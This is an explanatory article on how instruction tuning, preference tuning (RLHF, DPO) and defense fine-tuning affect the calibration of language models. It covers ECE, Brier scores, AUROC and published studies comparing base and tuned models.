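# How preference tuning and defense fine-tuning change the calibration of commercial language models

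## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated?

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a predictor is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and a language model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Glenn Brier published the best-known score for calibration in *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that neural networks were becoming less calibrated even as they made fewer classification errors.

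Developers train a language model in several rounds before selling it, and the finished model is usually less calibrated than the one they started with. Armed forces and intelligence agencies, which usually receive only the finished model, may then train it again on doctrine or intelligence reporting. This extra training may restore calibration or damage it further, depending on what each kind of training does to a model.

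### From base model to tuned model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It was followed by a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen math, code and general knowledge, and then a stage on long documents. The result is a base model. The division between base models and tuned models is a little blurred in practice, because the midtraining text deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning, similar to the material used in tuning.

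A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, answers in two sentences.

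A base model becomes a tuned model through any of three kinds of training. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example requests with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses, still one token at a time. Preference tuning uses comparisons between whole responses. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between responses, the developer trains a "reward model" to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The third kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as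 a check that the final answer to a math problem is correct.

Olmo 3's main tuned versions went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. That sequence is common but not required, and Ettinger and colleagues also released versions that went straight from the base model to RLVR.

Continued pretraining is further next-token training on text from one field, such as military doctrine manuals. It doesn't train the model to behave as an assistant, so a base model that has had only continued pretraining is still a base model. Defense fine-tuning can mean continued pretraining, instruction tuning or preference tuning on military or intelligence text, and these need not affect calibration in the same way.

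### The definition and the scores

Stated exactly, a model is calibrated if, for every confidence level c,

P(answer is right | confidence = c) = c

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer. A model is overconfident at a given confidence level if its accuracy there is lower than its confidence, and underconfident if its accuracy is higher. To show this in a reliability diagram, the analyst sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it.

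Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. With N answers in all, and nₘ of them in bin m,

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

A calibration error of zero is a perfect score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out two weaknesses of this measure. The score depends on how the bins are drawn, and a model can score zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

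The Brier score needs no bins. If pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong,

Brier = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score for an answer is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. If an answer has a true chance q of being right, reporting p gives an average score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Squaring the difference makes this average smallest at p = q, so reporting a probability above or below q makes it worse.

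Neither formula isolates discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is

AUROC = P(a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one)

with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC uses only the order of the confidence figures, so subtracting ten points from every figure leaves it untouched.

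A model can have perfect calibration with no discrimination, or perfect discrimination with poor calibration. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) consider a model that assigns 25% to every option of every four-option question. It is right a quarter of the time, so its ECE is zero, but it is useless because it is no more accurate than blind guessing and its AUROC is 0.5. By contrast, a model that is right on 60% of questions and assigns 95% to every right answer and 85% to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1. Anyone who discovers this pattern can filter out every error by rejecting answers with confidence below 90%. But the model's ECE is 0.37, and someone who takes the 85% at face value will accept answers that are always wrong.

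### A hundred answers, scored

Real models sit between these extremes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.13. For the Brier score, each right answer in the 90% group adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a group total of 12.5. The 70% group adds 7.5 and the 50% group adds 5. The total of 25 over 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.25, the same score the model would get by giving every answer 50% confidence. Its confidence figures carry some information, but its overconfidence cancels the benefit.

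Relabelling the three groups as 70%, 60% and 50% brings the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.227. The answers do not change, and the AUROC stays at a weak 0.59.

Why does the score not fall further? A standard decomposition, which Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, apply to human analysts, splits the Brier score into three terms:

Brier = variance of the outcomes − discrimination + miscalibration

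If a is the overall accuracy, the variance is a(1 − a). Discrimination is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and a, and miscalibration is the average squared distance between each group's confidence and its accuracy. For the hundred answers, variance minus discrimination plus miscalibration is 0.233 − 0.006 + 0.023 = 0.25. Relabelling can remove only the 0.023. Giving every answer a confidence of 63%, the overall accuracy, would score 0.233, so the model's ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones lowers the score by only 0.006.

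The variance term also makes Brier scores from different tests hard to compare. The blind guesser on four-option questions scores 0.1875, better than the relabelled model's 0.227, only because an event that happens 25% of the time varies less than one that happens 63% of the time.

Professional analysts can do far better than the model in the example. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts that a strategic intelligence unit had written over about six years, each with a numerical probability, and found a Brier score of 0.074 and an AUROC of 0.94. The miscalibration was mostly underconfidence. When they relabelled the forecasts with more extreme probabilities, for example changing 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%, the miscalibration term fell from 0.016 to 0.0021. The comparison with language models is loose, because the analysts chose what to forecast and about a fifth of the numerical forecasts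 were excluded for having ambiguous outcomes. Still, the study shows that these scores work on intelligence judgments as well as exam questions.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Unlike a human forecaster, who writes down one probability, a language model has several quantities that could count as its confidence. The choice among them can greatly change the scores above.

Answer probability comes straight from the model's output. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, so on a multiple-choice question one can read off the probabilities of the four letters and rescale them to sum to 1:

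confidence in A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D))

For a free-text answer, the usual choice is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. Seemingly minor details can change the results considerably. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, calculated ECE with and without the rescaling for five small open models, and the two results differed by 0.149 on average, more than the entire ECE in the worked example. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average answer probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. AUROC also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757, so the difference was not just one of scale.

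Companies that sell access to language models often don't give customers the probabilities of answers. Customers can instead estimate confidence from agreement, by asking the same question many times with the model's randomness switched on and taking the share of runs that give the most common answer. This works with any model but multiplies the cost. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared four confidence measures on the same long answers to science and math questions, 685,000 responses in all, and found that only agreement was well calibrated.

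*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports much less encouraging results. Students on a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 agreed with itself at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. The two results may be compatible, because the models Müller and colleagues tested wrote out their reasoning first and judged each option separately, whereas GPT-4.1 was not prompted to reason step by step. When the students asked the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to reason, its ECE fell from 0.30 to 0.22. However, a model can give the same wrong answer in all 50 samples, and a measure based on agreement would then assign that answer full confidence.

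The easiest measure to obtain is stated confidence, where the user asks the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly likely". *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private four-option questions to 15 commercial models from 2025 and early 2026 and asked for a probability with each answer. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 for the best two models to 0.367 for the worst. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing blindly and always stating 25%. The questions were deliberately awkward, and a quarter of them had answers that no model could look up or work out, so the scores don't measure performance in everyday use. They do show how widely models on sale at the same time can differ.

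In a hybrid method called P(True), researchers ask the model whether its own answer is true and measure the probability of the token "True" instead of reading the written reply.

The two readings of a single model's confidence, answer probability and stated percentage, can give very different results. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3 30B had an ECE of 0.04 by answer probability and 0.40 by stated percentage on the same general-knowledge benchmark, counting all four options of each question. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that their five small models stated confidence 25 to 60 points above the answer probability for the same questions on a hard ten-option test. The readings also rank answers differently. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*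 (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of only 0.135 between stated confidence and answer probability from one question to the next, across 30 open models and eight classification tasks.

The claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reading, the prompt and the questions. No single reading is always best. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset that Kim and Kang tried, changing the text before the answer reversed whether stated confidence or answer probability had the lower ECE. A low ECE can also mislead. Müller and colleagues explain that a model whose confidence has collapsed to nearly the same high figure everywhere will have a small ECE on any test where its accuracy happens to match that figure, even though its confidence no longer distinguishes one answer from another.

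### What an analyst does with the number

An analyst or planner with a hundred model outputs and time to check fifty has to decide which fifty. Discrimination determines whether checking the least confident ones first will catch most of the errors, and calibration determines whether it is safe to stop there. In the worked example, checking the 50 less confident answers catches 22 of the 37 errors. The other 15 are in the 90% group, which would contain only 5 errors if the label were calibrated. Frontier models present the same problem. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six labs on questions with buried evidence, and 120 of the 167 wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80 or above. Developers' documents seldom help a buyer anticipate this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model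 families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Underconfidence also wastes time, since it leads people to check correct work, but Mandel and Barnes judge that overconfidence will usually do more harm in intelligence work.

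## How much calibration do chat models lose, and at which training step?

### The GPT-4 plots

The best-known evidence that tuning damages calibration is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023). They compare the base and tuned versions of GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI drew them from the probabilities each model gave to the answer letters A, B, C and D. The ECE printed on the plots is 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the tuned model.

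That is a tenfold increase, but 0.074 looks small partly because OpenAI counted all four answer options. Both models give most of the wrong options a probability near zero, and these add little to the error. In another test in the same report, GPT-4 answered 85.5% of English MMLU questions correctly. A model with that accuracy that always put 100% on its chosen letter would have an ECE of only 0.0725 counting all four options, or 0.145 counting only the chosen letter. The tuned GPT-4 may therefore have been about as overconfident as its accuracy allowed. This inference is rough because OpenAI did not say which questions it used for the calibration test, and harder ones would have left more room for error.

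The plots don't show which training step reduced calibration. The tuned model's plot is labeled "ppo", short for proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. But GPT-4's tuning also included supervised training, and OpenAI published no plot of the model between the two stages. Although tuning reduced calibration, RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

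Commercial developers have published little on calibration since then, so the newer evidence comes from open models, whose developers release both the base and the tuned version.

### Six open models on the same benchmark

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran a similar comparison on MMLU with six pairs of open models. They also checked whether the prompt format affected the results, which OpenAI's plots did not show. Chat models normally receive text in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's messages from the model's replies. Base models don't use one, so a difference between the two kinds of model could come from the format instead of the training. The researchers therefore ran each tuned model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with its own chat template.

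| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template | Accuracy, base → tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 63% → 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74% → 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 68% → 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81% → 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49% → 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73% → 74% |
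| Mean | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 68% → 73% |

With the plain prompt, tuning tripled the average ECE, from 0.062 to 0.193. The template added another 0.027, so about five-sixths of the total increase came from tuning. Accuracy also rose in every pair, so a customer who picks the tuned model gets more correct answers, but the model's confidence is a less reliable guide to how likely each answer is to be correct.

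The loss varied widely across models. Llama 3.1 70B's ECE nearly doubled, while Gemma 3 4B's rose almost sevenfold. Within each family, the larger model lost at most about half as much calibration as the smaller one. Frontier models might lose even less if that pattern holds, but three families are weak evidence for it, and GPT-4 lost a lot of calibration.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options, as OpenAI's did, but their highest values are too high for that. Tuned Gemma 3 4B is right 58% of the time and has a reported ECE of 0.42. If it put all its probability on one letter every time, its ECE would be 0.21 over all four options and 0.42 over the chosen option alone. The reported figures therefore probably cover only the chosen option, in which case they should not be compared with GPT-4's 0.074.

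On that reading, the Brier scores from the same experiment show that for four of the six tuned models (one of them narrowly), the model's stated confidence predicts correctness less well than simply assigning every answer the model's overall accuracy. All six base models do better than this simple rule.

### Confident errors on factual questions

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked for cases where a model invents a name and presents it with near certainty, an error that a multiple-choice test cannot catch. They put 22,267 questions to five pairs of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which answered in free text. Of these questions, 12,509 came from PopQA, which is built from Wikidata entries and includes many obscure subjects, and 9,758 came from TriviaQA, a collection by trivia enthusiasts. The researchers then counted the "confident errors", meaning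 wrong answers with an answer probability of 95% or more.

| Model | Confident errors, base → tuned | Accuracy of answers at 95% or more | ECE | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 96% → 75% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 52% → 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 97% → 74% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 46% → 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 97% → 89% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 55% → 46% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 97% → 89% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 58% → 48% |
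| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 96% → 77% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 51% → 43% |

Tuning multiplied the number of wrong answers given at 95% confidence or more by 10 to 35. Some of that increase came from the tuned models giving answers at that confidence two to four times as often as the base models, and many of the extra answers were right. But the confident answers also became less accurate. Based on Huang and colleagues' counts, the share that were wrong rose from about one in 30 for the base models to between one in ten and one in four for the tuned models.

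Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were real mistakes, not quirks of the automatic scoring. The errors were most frequent for fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Many of the minor officials, units and places in intelligence reporting presumably fall in or below that range.

Overall accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points, which accounts for part of the rise in ECE. If a model's confidence stays the same while its accuracy drops by about nine points, the average here, it becomes up to nine points more overconfident. ECE rose by 0.29 on average, so lost accuracy explains at most about a third of the rise.

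Accuracy may not have fallen at all. Huang and colleagues also report results by dataset, and in those, accuracy rises with tuning in all four pairs that appear in both sets of results. Mistral 7B, for instance, goes from 36% to 48% overall. They do not explain the conflict. The base models' counts of confident errors also vary between experiments. Llama 3.1 8B has 38 in the main results, 23 in the results by dataset and 63 in a third experiment. A multiple such as 35 is unreliable when the denominator is so small. The direction of the effect is much more certain, because in the results by dataset the tuned models still make at least ten times as many confident errors as the base models, and ECE still rises from below 0.05 to about 0.2 or more.

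The confidence measure needs some care too. Huang and colleagues used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is not the probability of the answer as a whole. Suppose a model is torn between two names and gives 50% to the first token of each. The name it picks has two more tokens, which follow almost automatically. Its measured confidence is then

(0.5 × 1 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.79

although its choice was a coin toss. Filler words do the opposite. There are many ways to phrase a sentence, so each word of "The official capital is" gets a middling probability and drags the average down. Two models that are equally sure of a fact can therefore score differently just because one answers with a name and the other with a sentence.

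### How much is the chat template to blame?

Huang and colleagues ran their own template test on three pairs, and the template came out looking worse than it did on MMLU.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Tuned, bare prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Even without the template, the tuned models made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the training has an effect of its own. But dropping the template removed 49% of the added errors for Mistral 7B, 66% for Qwen3 8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. Huang and colleagues' counts therefore do not support their claim that the training caused most of the increase.

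However, this test gave the base and tuned models different prompts. The base models' prompt contained two worked examples and an instruction to reply with only a name, while the tuned models' bare prompt contained only the question. Without the examples, a tuned model may well reply in a full sentence, which lowers its measured confidence and can move an error below the 95% threshold. The MMLU test used the same prompt for both models and measured confidence from a single letter, so its estimate that the template causes about a sixth of the loss is more trustworthy, at least for multiple-choice questions. The template's share could be considerably larger for free-text answers.

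### The same model after each training step

The tuned models discussed so far are all finished releases, so they can't show which training step harms calibration. That requires copies of the same model saved after each step, which exist for only a few models, including Tülu 3 8B. Its developers started from Llama 3.1 8B and published the model after instruction tuning (SFT), after preference tuning by DPO, and after RLVR. Huang and colleagues put their 22,267 questions to the base model and these three versions. Answers averaged about three tokens for all four, so differences in length can't explain the results.

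| Version | Confident errors | Accuracy of answers at 95% or more | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 96% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 92% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 88% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 87% | 1.94 |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible first tokens of its answer. The base model's entropy of 3.63 is equivalent to an even split among about 38 tokens, and the final value of 1.94 to one among about seven. As entropy fell, the model's most confident answers became less accurate. The fall in entropy alone would not show a loss of calibration, because a model that becomes more accurate should also become more confident.

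Every training step added confident errors in this model, and which step looks worst depends on the measure. SFT multiplied them by four, the largest proportional increase, and also reduced entropy the most. DPO added the most errors, 363, compared with 195 for SFT and 231 for RLVR. The accuracy of the most confident answers fell by about four points with SFT, three and a half with DPO and two with RLVR.

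The pattern was different for Mistral 7B. Huang and colleagues tested Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on Mistral 7B with SFT and then DPO. At a 95% confidence threshold, the base model made 186 confident errors, the SFT version 13, and the DPO version 655. The count fell after SFT because the model had started answering in sentences of about ten tokens or more, where the base model gave three-token answers, and the filler words lowered its measured confidence. At an 80% threshold, the SFT version made 1,473 confident errors and the base model 1,341, so instruction tuning made this model slightly worse by that count. The DPO version gave even longer answers than the SFT version but still made far more confident errors at 95%.

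A measure that does not depend on wording gives similar results. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used string matching or another language model to group 50 answers to each question by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They then measured how much the answers agreed. They tested Mistral 7B and two models built from it, one with SFT only and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO model was badly miscalibrated, but the base and SFT models were better calibrated.

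Nakkiran and colleagues had expected this from theory, because pretraining and SFT both use a next-token loss that penalizes miscalibrated probabilities, and DPO does not. Their argument allows exceptions, and the Tülu 3 results suggest that SFT can reduce calibration in practice. Zephyr's SFT stage used 200,000 chat dialogues, while Tülu 3's used a curated mix of 940,000 examples.

The most controlled evidence on preference tuning comes from Huang and colleagues, who varied only the amount of DPO. Mistral 7B's ECE rose from 0.282 after one pass through the preference data to 0.410 after ten. Accuracy also fell, from 47.6% to 42.9%, but this can explain at most 0.047 of the 0.128 rise in ECE. Confident errors climbed from 1,630 to a peak of 2,409 after eight passes. Ten passes is a stress test rather than normal practice, and some models seem less affected. Unlike with Mistral 7B, DPO did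 not keep widening the gap between Qwen3 8B's first and second choices of token.

### Two older studies that blame preference tuning less

The first studies to separate the steps, both from 2023, reached milder conclusions about RLHF. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues tuned LLaMA 7B themselves, which let them change one thing at a time. They measured calibration on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, producing the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

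Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, but how much worse depended on the dataset. Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written seed tasks, harmed it most. OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote, harmed it less at the same size. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because OpenAssistant's responses are more varied than Alpaca's, which cluster around similar content. They say this explanation is partly intuition, and they did not test variety separately from human authorship.

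The training method also affected calibration. LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, harmed calibration only slightly. Its calibration error barely grew with more passes through the data, while the error from full fine-tuning grew visibly with each pass. On MMLU, the models trained on OpenAssistant, and those trained on Alpaca with LoRA, were better calibrated than the base model after one pass. Zhu and colleagues think this may be because the models had learned to follow the instructions in the test.

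They then applied RLHF to the model they had tuned on Alpaca, and its ECE did not get significantly worse, even after three passes. This finding is the basis for the claim that instruction tuning does the harm and RLHF adds little, but it is not a good guide to what heavy preference tuning does to a well-calibrated model. They used LoRA for the RLHF stage, and LoRA had already limited the damage from instruction tuning in their own experiments. They also started from the version that instruction tuning had harmed most.

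*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) also used LLaMA 7B and MMLU, and in one case RLHF improved calibration. The paper's calibration score is the average squared distance between the points of the reliability diagram and the diagonal, so its square root gives a typical gap in percentage points.

| Model | Squared distance | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, base | 0.0212 | 15 points |
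| Base + RLHF | 0.0162 | 13 points |
| Base + instruction tuning | 0.0081 | 9 points |
| Base + instruction tuning + RLHF | 0.0102 | 10 points |

Two of these results conflict with the newer evidence. Instruction tuning on about 12,000 examples made the model much better calibrated, and RLHF applied directly to the base model improved calibration slightly. But that RLHF run did not significantly raise the reward model's score, so it is weak evidence about the effects of successful preference tuning. When Mukobi and colleagues applied RLHF to the instruction-tuned model, the reward rose substantially and calibration got slightly worse.

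SuperHF, the method the paper proposes, generates several answers, keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and trains the model to reproduce that answer with an ordinary next-token loss. Starting from the instruction-tuned model, it did better than RLHF on both reward and calibration, cutting the squared distance to 0.0050. If that result holds for larger models, the calibration loss comes from how RLHF and DPO use preferences, not from the preferences themselves.

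*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) reports an exception from outside text-only models. It measured calibration before and after fine-tuning for LLaVA and Qwen-VL, two families of models that answer questions about pictures. ECE improved more often than it worsened, while accuracy and average confidence both rose. LLaVA's developers built it on Vicuna, a language model that had already gone through chat tuning, so the fine-tuning mainly taught a tuned model to handle pictures. For LLaVA, at least, the results therefore don't compare a base model with a tuned one, but they do show that further training of a tuned model need not make calibration worse.

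### Reasoning before the answer

In most of these tests, the models answered straight away. Many commercial models now write out their reasoning first, which can harm calibration even in an untuned model. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, asking for a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. They used two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions, but asked for step-by-step reasoning only on the math.

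Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every test, including on math and for models with fewer than a billion parameters. When the same models reasoned before answering, they became underconfident. Suppose a model works through a grade-school problem 50 times, getting the right answer 30 times and various wrong answers the other 20. Its most common answer is right, but its confidence in that answer is only 60%. Across all the problems, the most common answer was almost always right, so accuracy was far above confidence.

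Their explanation is that a model can be calibrated in this sense only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. This is easy for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a long calculation, which the model has to work through first. To test the idea, they trained small add-ons to base models from the Qwen2.5 family to predict, from the question alone, the spread of answers the model would eventually give. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted this spread well, and the add-on failed mostly on the reasoning cases.

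When the tuned models reasoned, they were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on a harder set made up mostly of competition-style problems. The effect of reasoning therefore depends on whether a model starts out overconfident or underconfident, because anything that raises accuracy more than agreement will improve calibration in the first case and worsen it in the second. This may be why reasoning lowered the ECE of GPT-4.1 mini in Ding's tests.

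### Why the studies disagree about the steps

| Study | Starting model | Measure | Effect of instruction tuning | Effect of preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | ECE from answer probability | Worse, depending on data and method | Little change |
| Mukobi and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | Squared distance from the diagonal | Better | Slightly better from base, slightly worse after instruction tuning |
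| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Agreement between 50 answers | Much less harm than DPO | Much worse |
| Huang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Errors above a confidence threshold | Slightly worse at 80% | Much worse |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Errors at 95% or more | Worse | Worse |

The results on preference tuning conflict less than they seem to. The two studies that found little harm or a benefit used RLHF that was restrained by LoRA or that failed to raise the reward. Calibration suffered wherever preference tuning demonstrably worked, though only slightly in Mukobi and colleagues' study. Commercial developers tune their models hard enough to change how they behave, so the newer results are probably the better guide to the models they sell. This argument has a gap, because the newer results are for DPO and the older ones for RLHF, and none of these studies compared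 the two on the same model.

The effect of instruction tuning is harder to generalize about. It seems to depend heavily on the starting model. The original LLaMA 7B's confidence typically differed from its accuracy by 15 percentage points on MMLU, so a little training in how to answer exam questions could improve its calibration substantially. Llama 3.1 8B has an ECE of 0.066 on the same benchmark before any tuning, and most changes to a model that well calibrated will make it worse. The data matters too, as the contrast between Alpaca and OpenAssistant shows. Instruction-tuning datasets range from 11,000 volunteer-written dialogues to nearly a million curated examples, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect.

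The choice of measure can reverse a finding. Using answer probabilities, Zhu and colleagues found that larger base models were generally better calibrated, but Nakkiran and colleagues, using agreement, found no such trend. The squared distance in the SuperHF study ignores how many answers fall into each bin, so a few unusual answers can change it, whereas ECE gives more weight to bins with more answers. A count of errors above a confidence threshold covers only that part of the confidence range. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B makes 93% fewer errors than its base model at 95% confidence, but 10% more at 80%.

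## Why does preference tuning make a model overconfident?

Pretraining penalizes a model when its probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text. Preference tuning instead rewards a model for responses that people like, and its objective does not require the model's probabilities to match how often those responses are right. Some explanations of the resulting overconfidence concern the mathematics of that objective, while others concern a bias towards confident answers in the people and reward models that rate the responses.

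### Why next-token training produces calibration

Next-token training uses log loss. For each token in the text, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If an answer turns out right a fraction q of the time and the model gives it probability p, the average penalty is

loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = q, so the best strategy is to report the true frequency. A score with that property is a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is another, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) notes.

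Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time. If each question has two possible answers, the model's average loss is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673, and training is a search for changes like this. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no change of this kind would lower its loss. It is plausible, but only assumed, that pretraining finds all the improvements that are easy to learn.

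Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a simpler argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They take every response to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those probabilities by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the absolute slope of the loss equals the gap between the total probability the model gives those responses and how often they occur in the training text. If the gap is not zero, a small change in s would reduce the loss. This establishes calibration at only one threshold, which is weaker than an ECE of zero.

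Both arguments are about matching the training text, so a base model's calibration on facts also depends on that text being mostly right. Even a calibrated base model makes mistakes. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that replied "I don't know" to those questions would make fewer errors, but it would no longer match the distribution of its training text. Tuning can therefore reasonably aim to change the base model's probabilities to some extent.

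### What preference tuning optimizes

RLHF looks for the model that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(tuned model, reference model)

The reference model is the model as it stood before preference tuning, usually after instruction tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the solution, which they credit to the inventors of DPO:

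P(answer) = P_ref(answer) × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With only two answers, this means multiplying the odds between them by exp(reward advantage / β).

Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 60% and the other 40%, β is 0.1, and the first answer has a reward advantage of 0.2. Tuning multiplies the odds on the first answer by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The odds go from 1.5 to 11.1, and the probability rises to about 92%. If the second answer instead gets the same advantage because it sounds more confident, its probability rises from 40% to about 83%.

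Developers usually fit reward models so that the chance that a person prefers the first answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−advantage)), which is 55% for an advantage of 0.2. That slight majority is enough to raise the model's probability of giving the first answer from 60% to 92%. With β at 1, the probability would rise only to 65%.

What the reward tracks determines whether the sharper probabilities are overconfident. For example, if the reference model is calibrated on a set of 100 questions and gives one answer 60% probability and another 40% on each, the first answer is right on 60 of them and the second on 40.

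| The reward favors | Average confidence | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first answer every time | 92% | 60% | Overconfident by 32 points |
| The second answer every time | 83% | 40% | Overconfident by 43 points |
| Whichever answer is right | 88% | 100% | Underconfident by 12 points |

So a reward can justify the extra confidence only if it carries new information about the truth, rather than just repeating the model's own leaning or tracking style. People comparing two chat responses can often tell which is clearer, but they are less likely to know which of two obscure names is correct. This may be part of the reason confident errors are most common on fairly obscure subjects.

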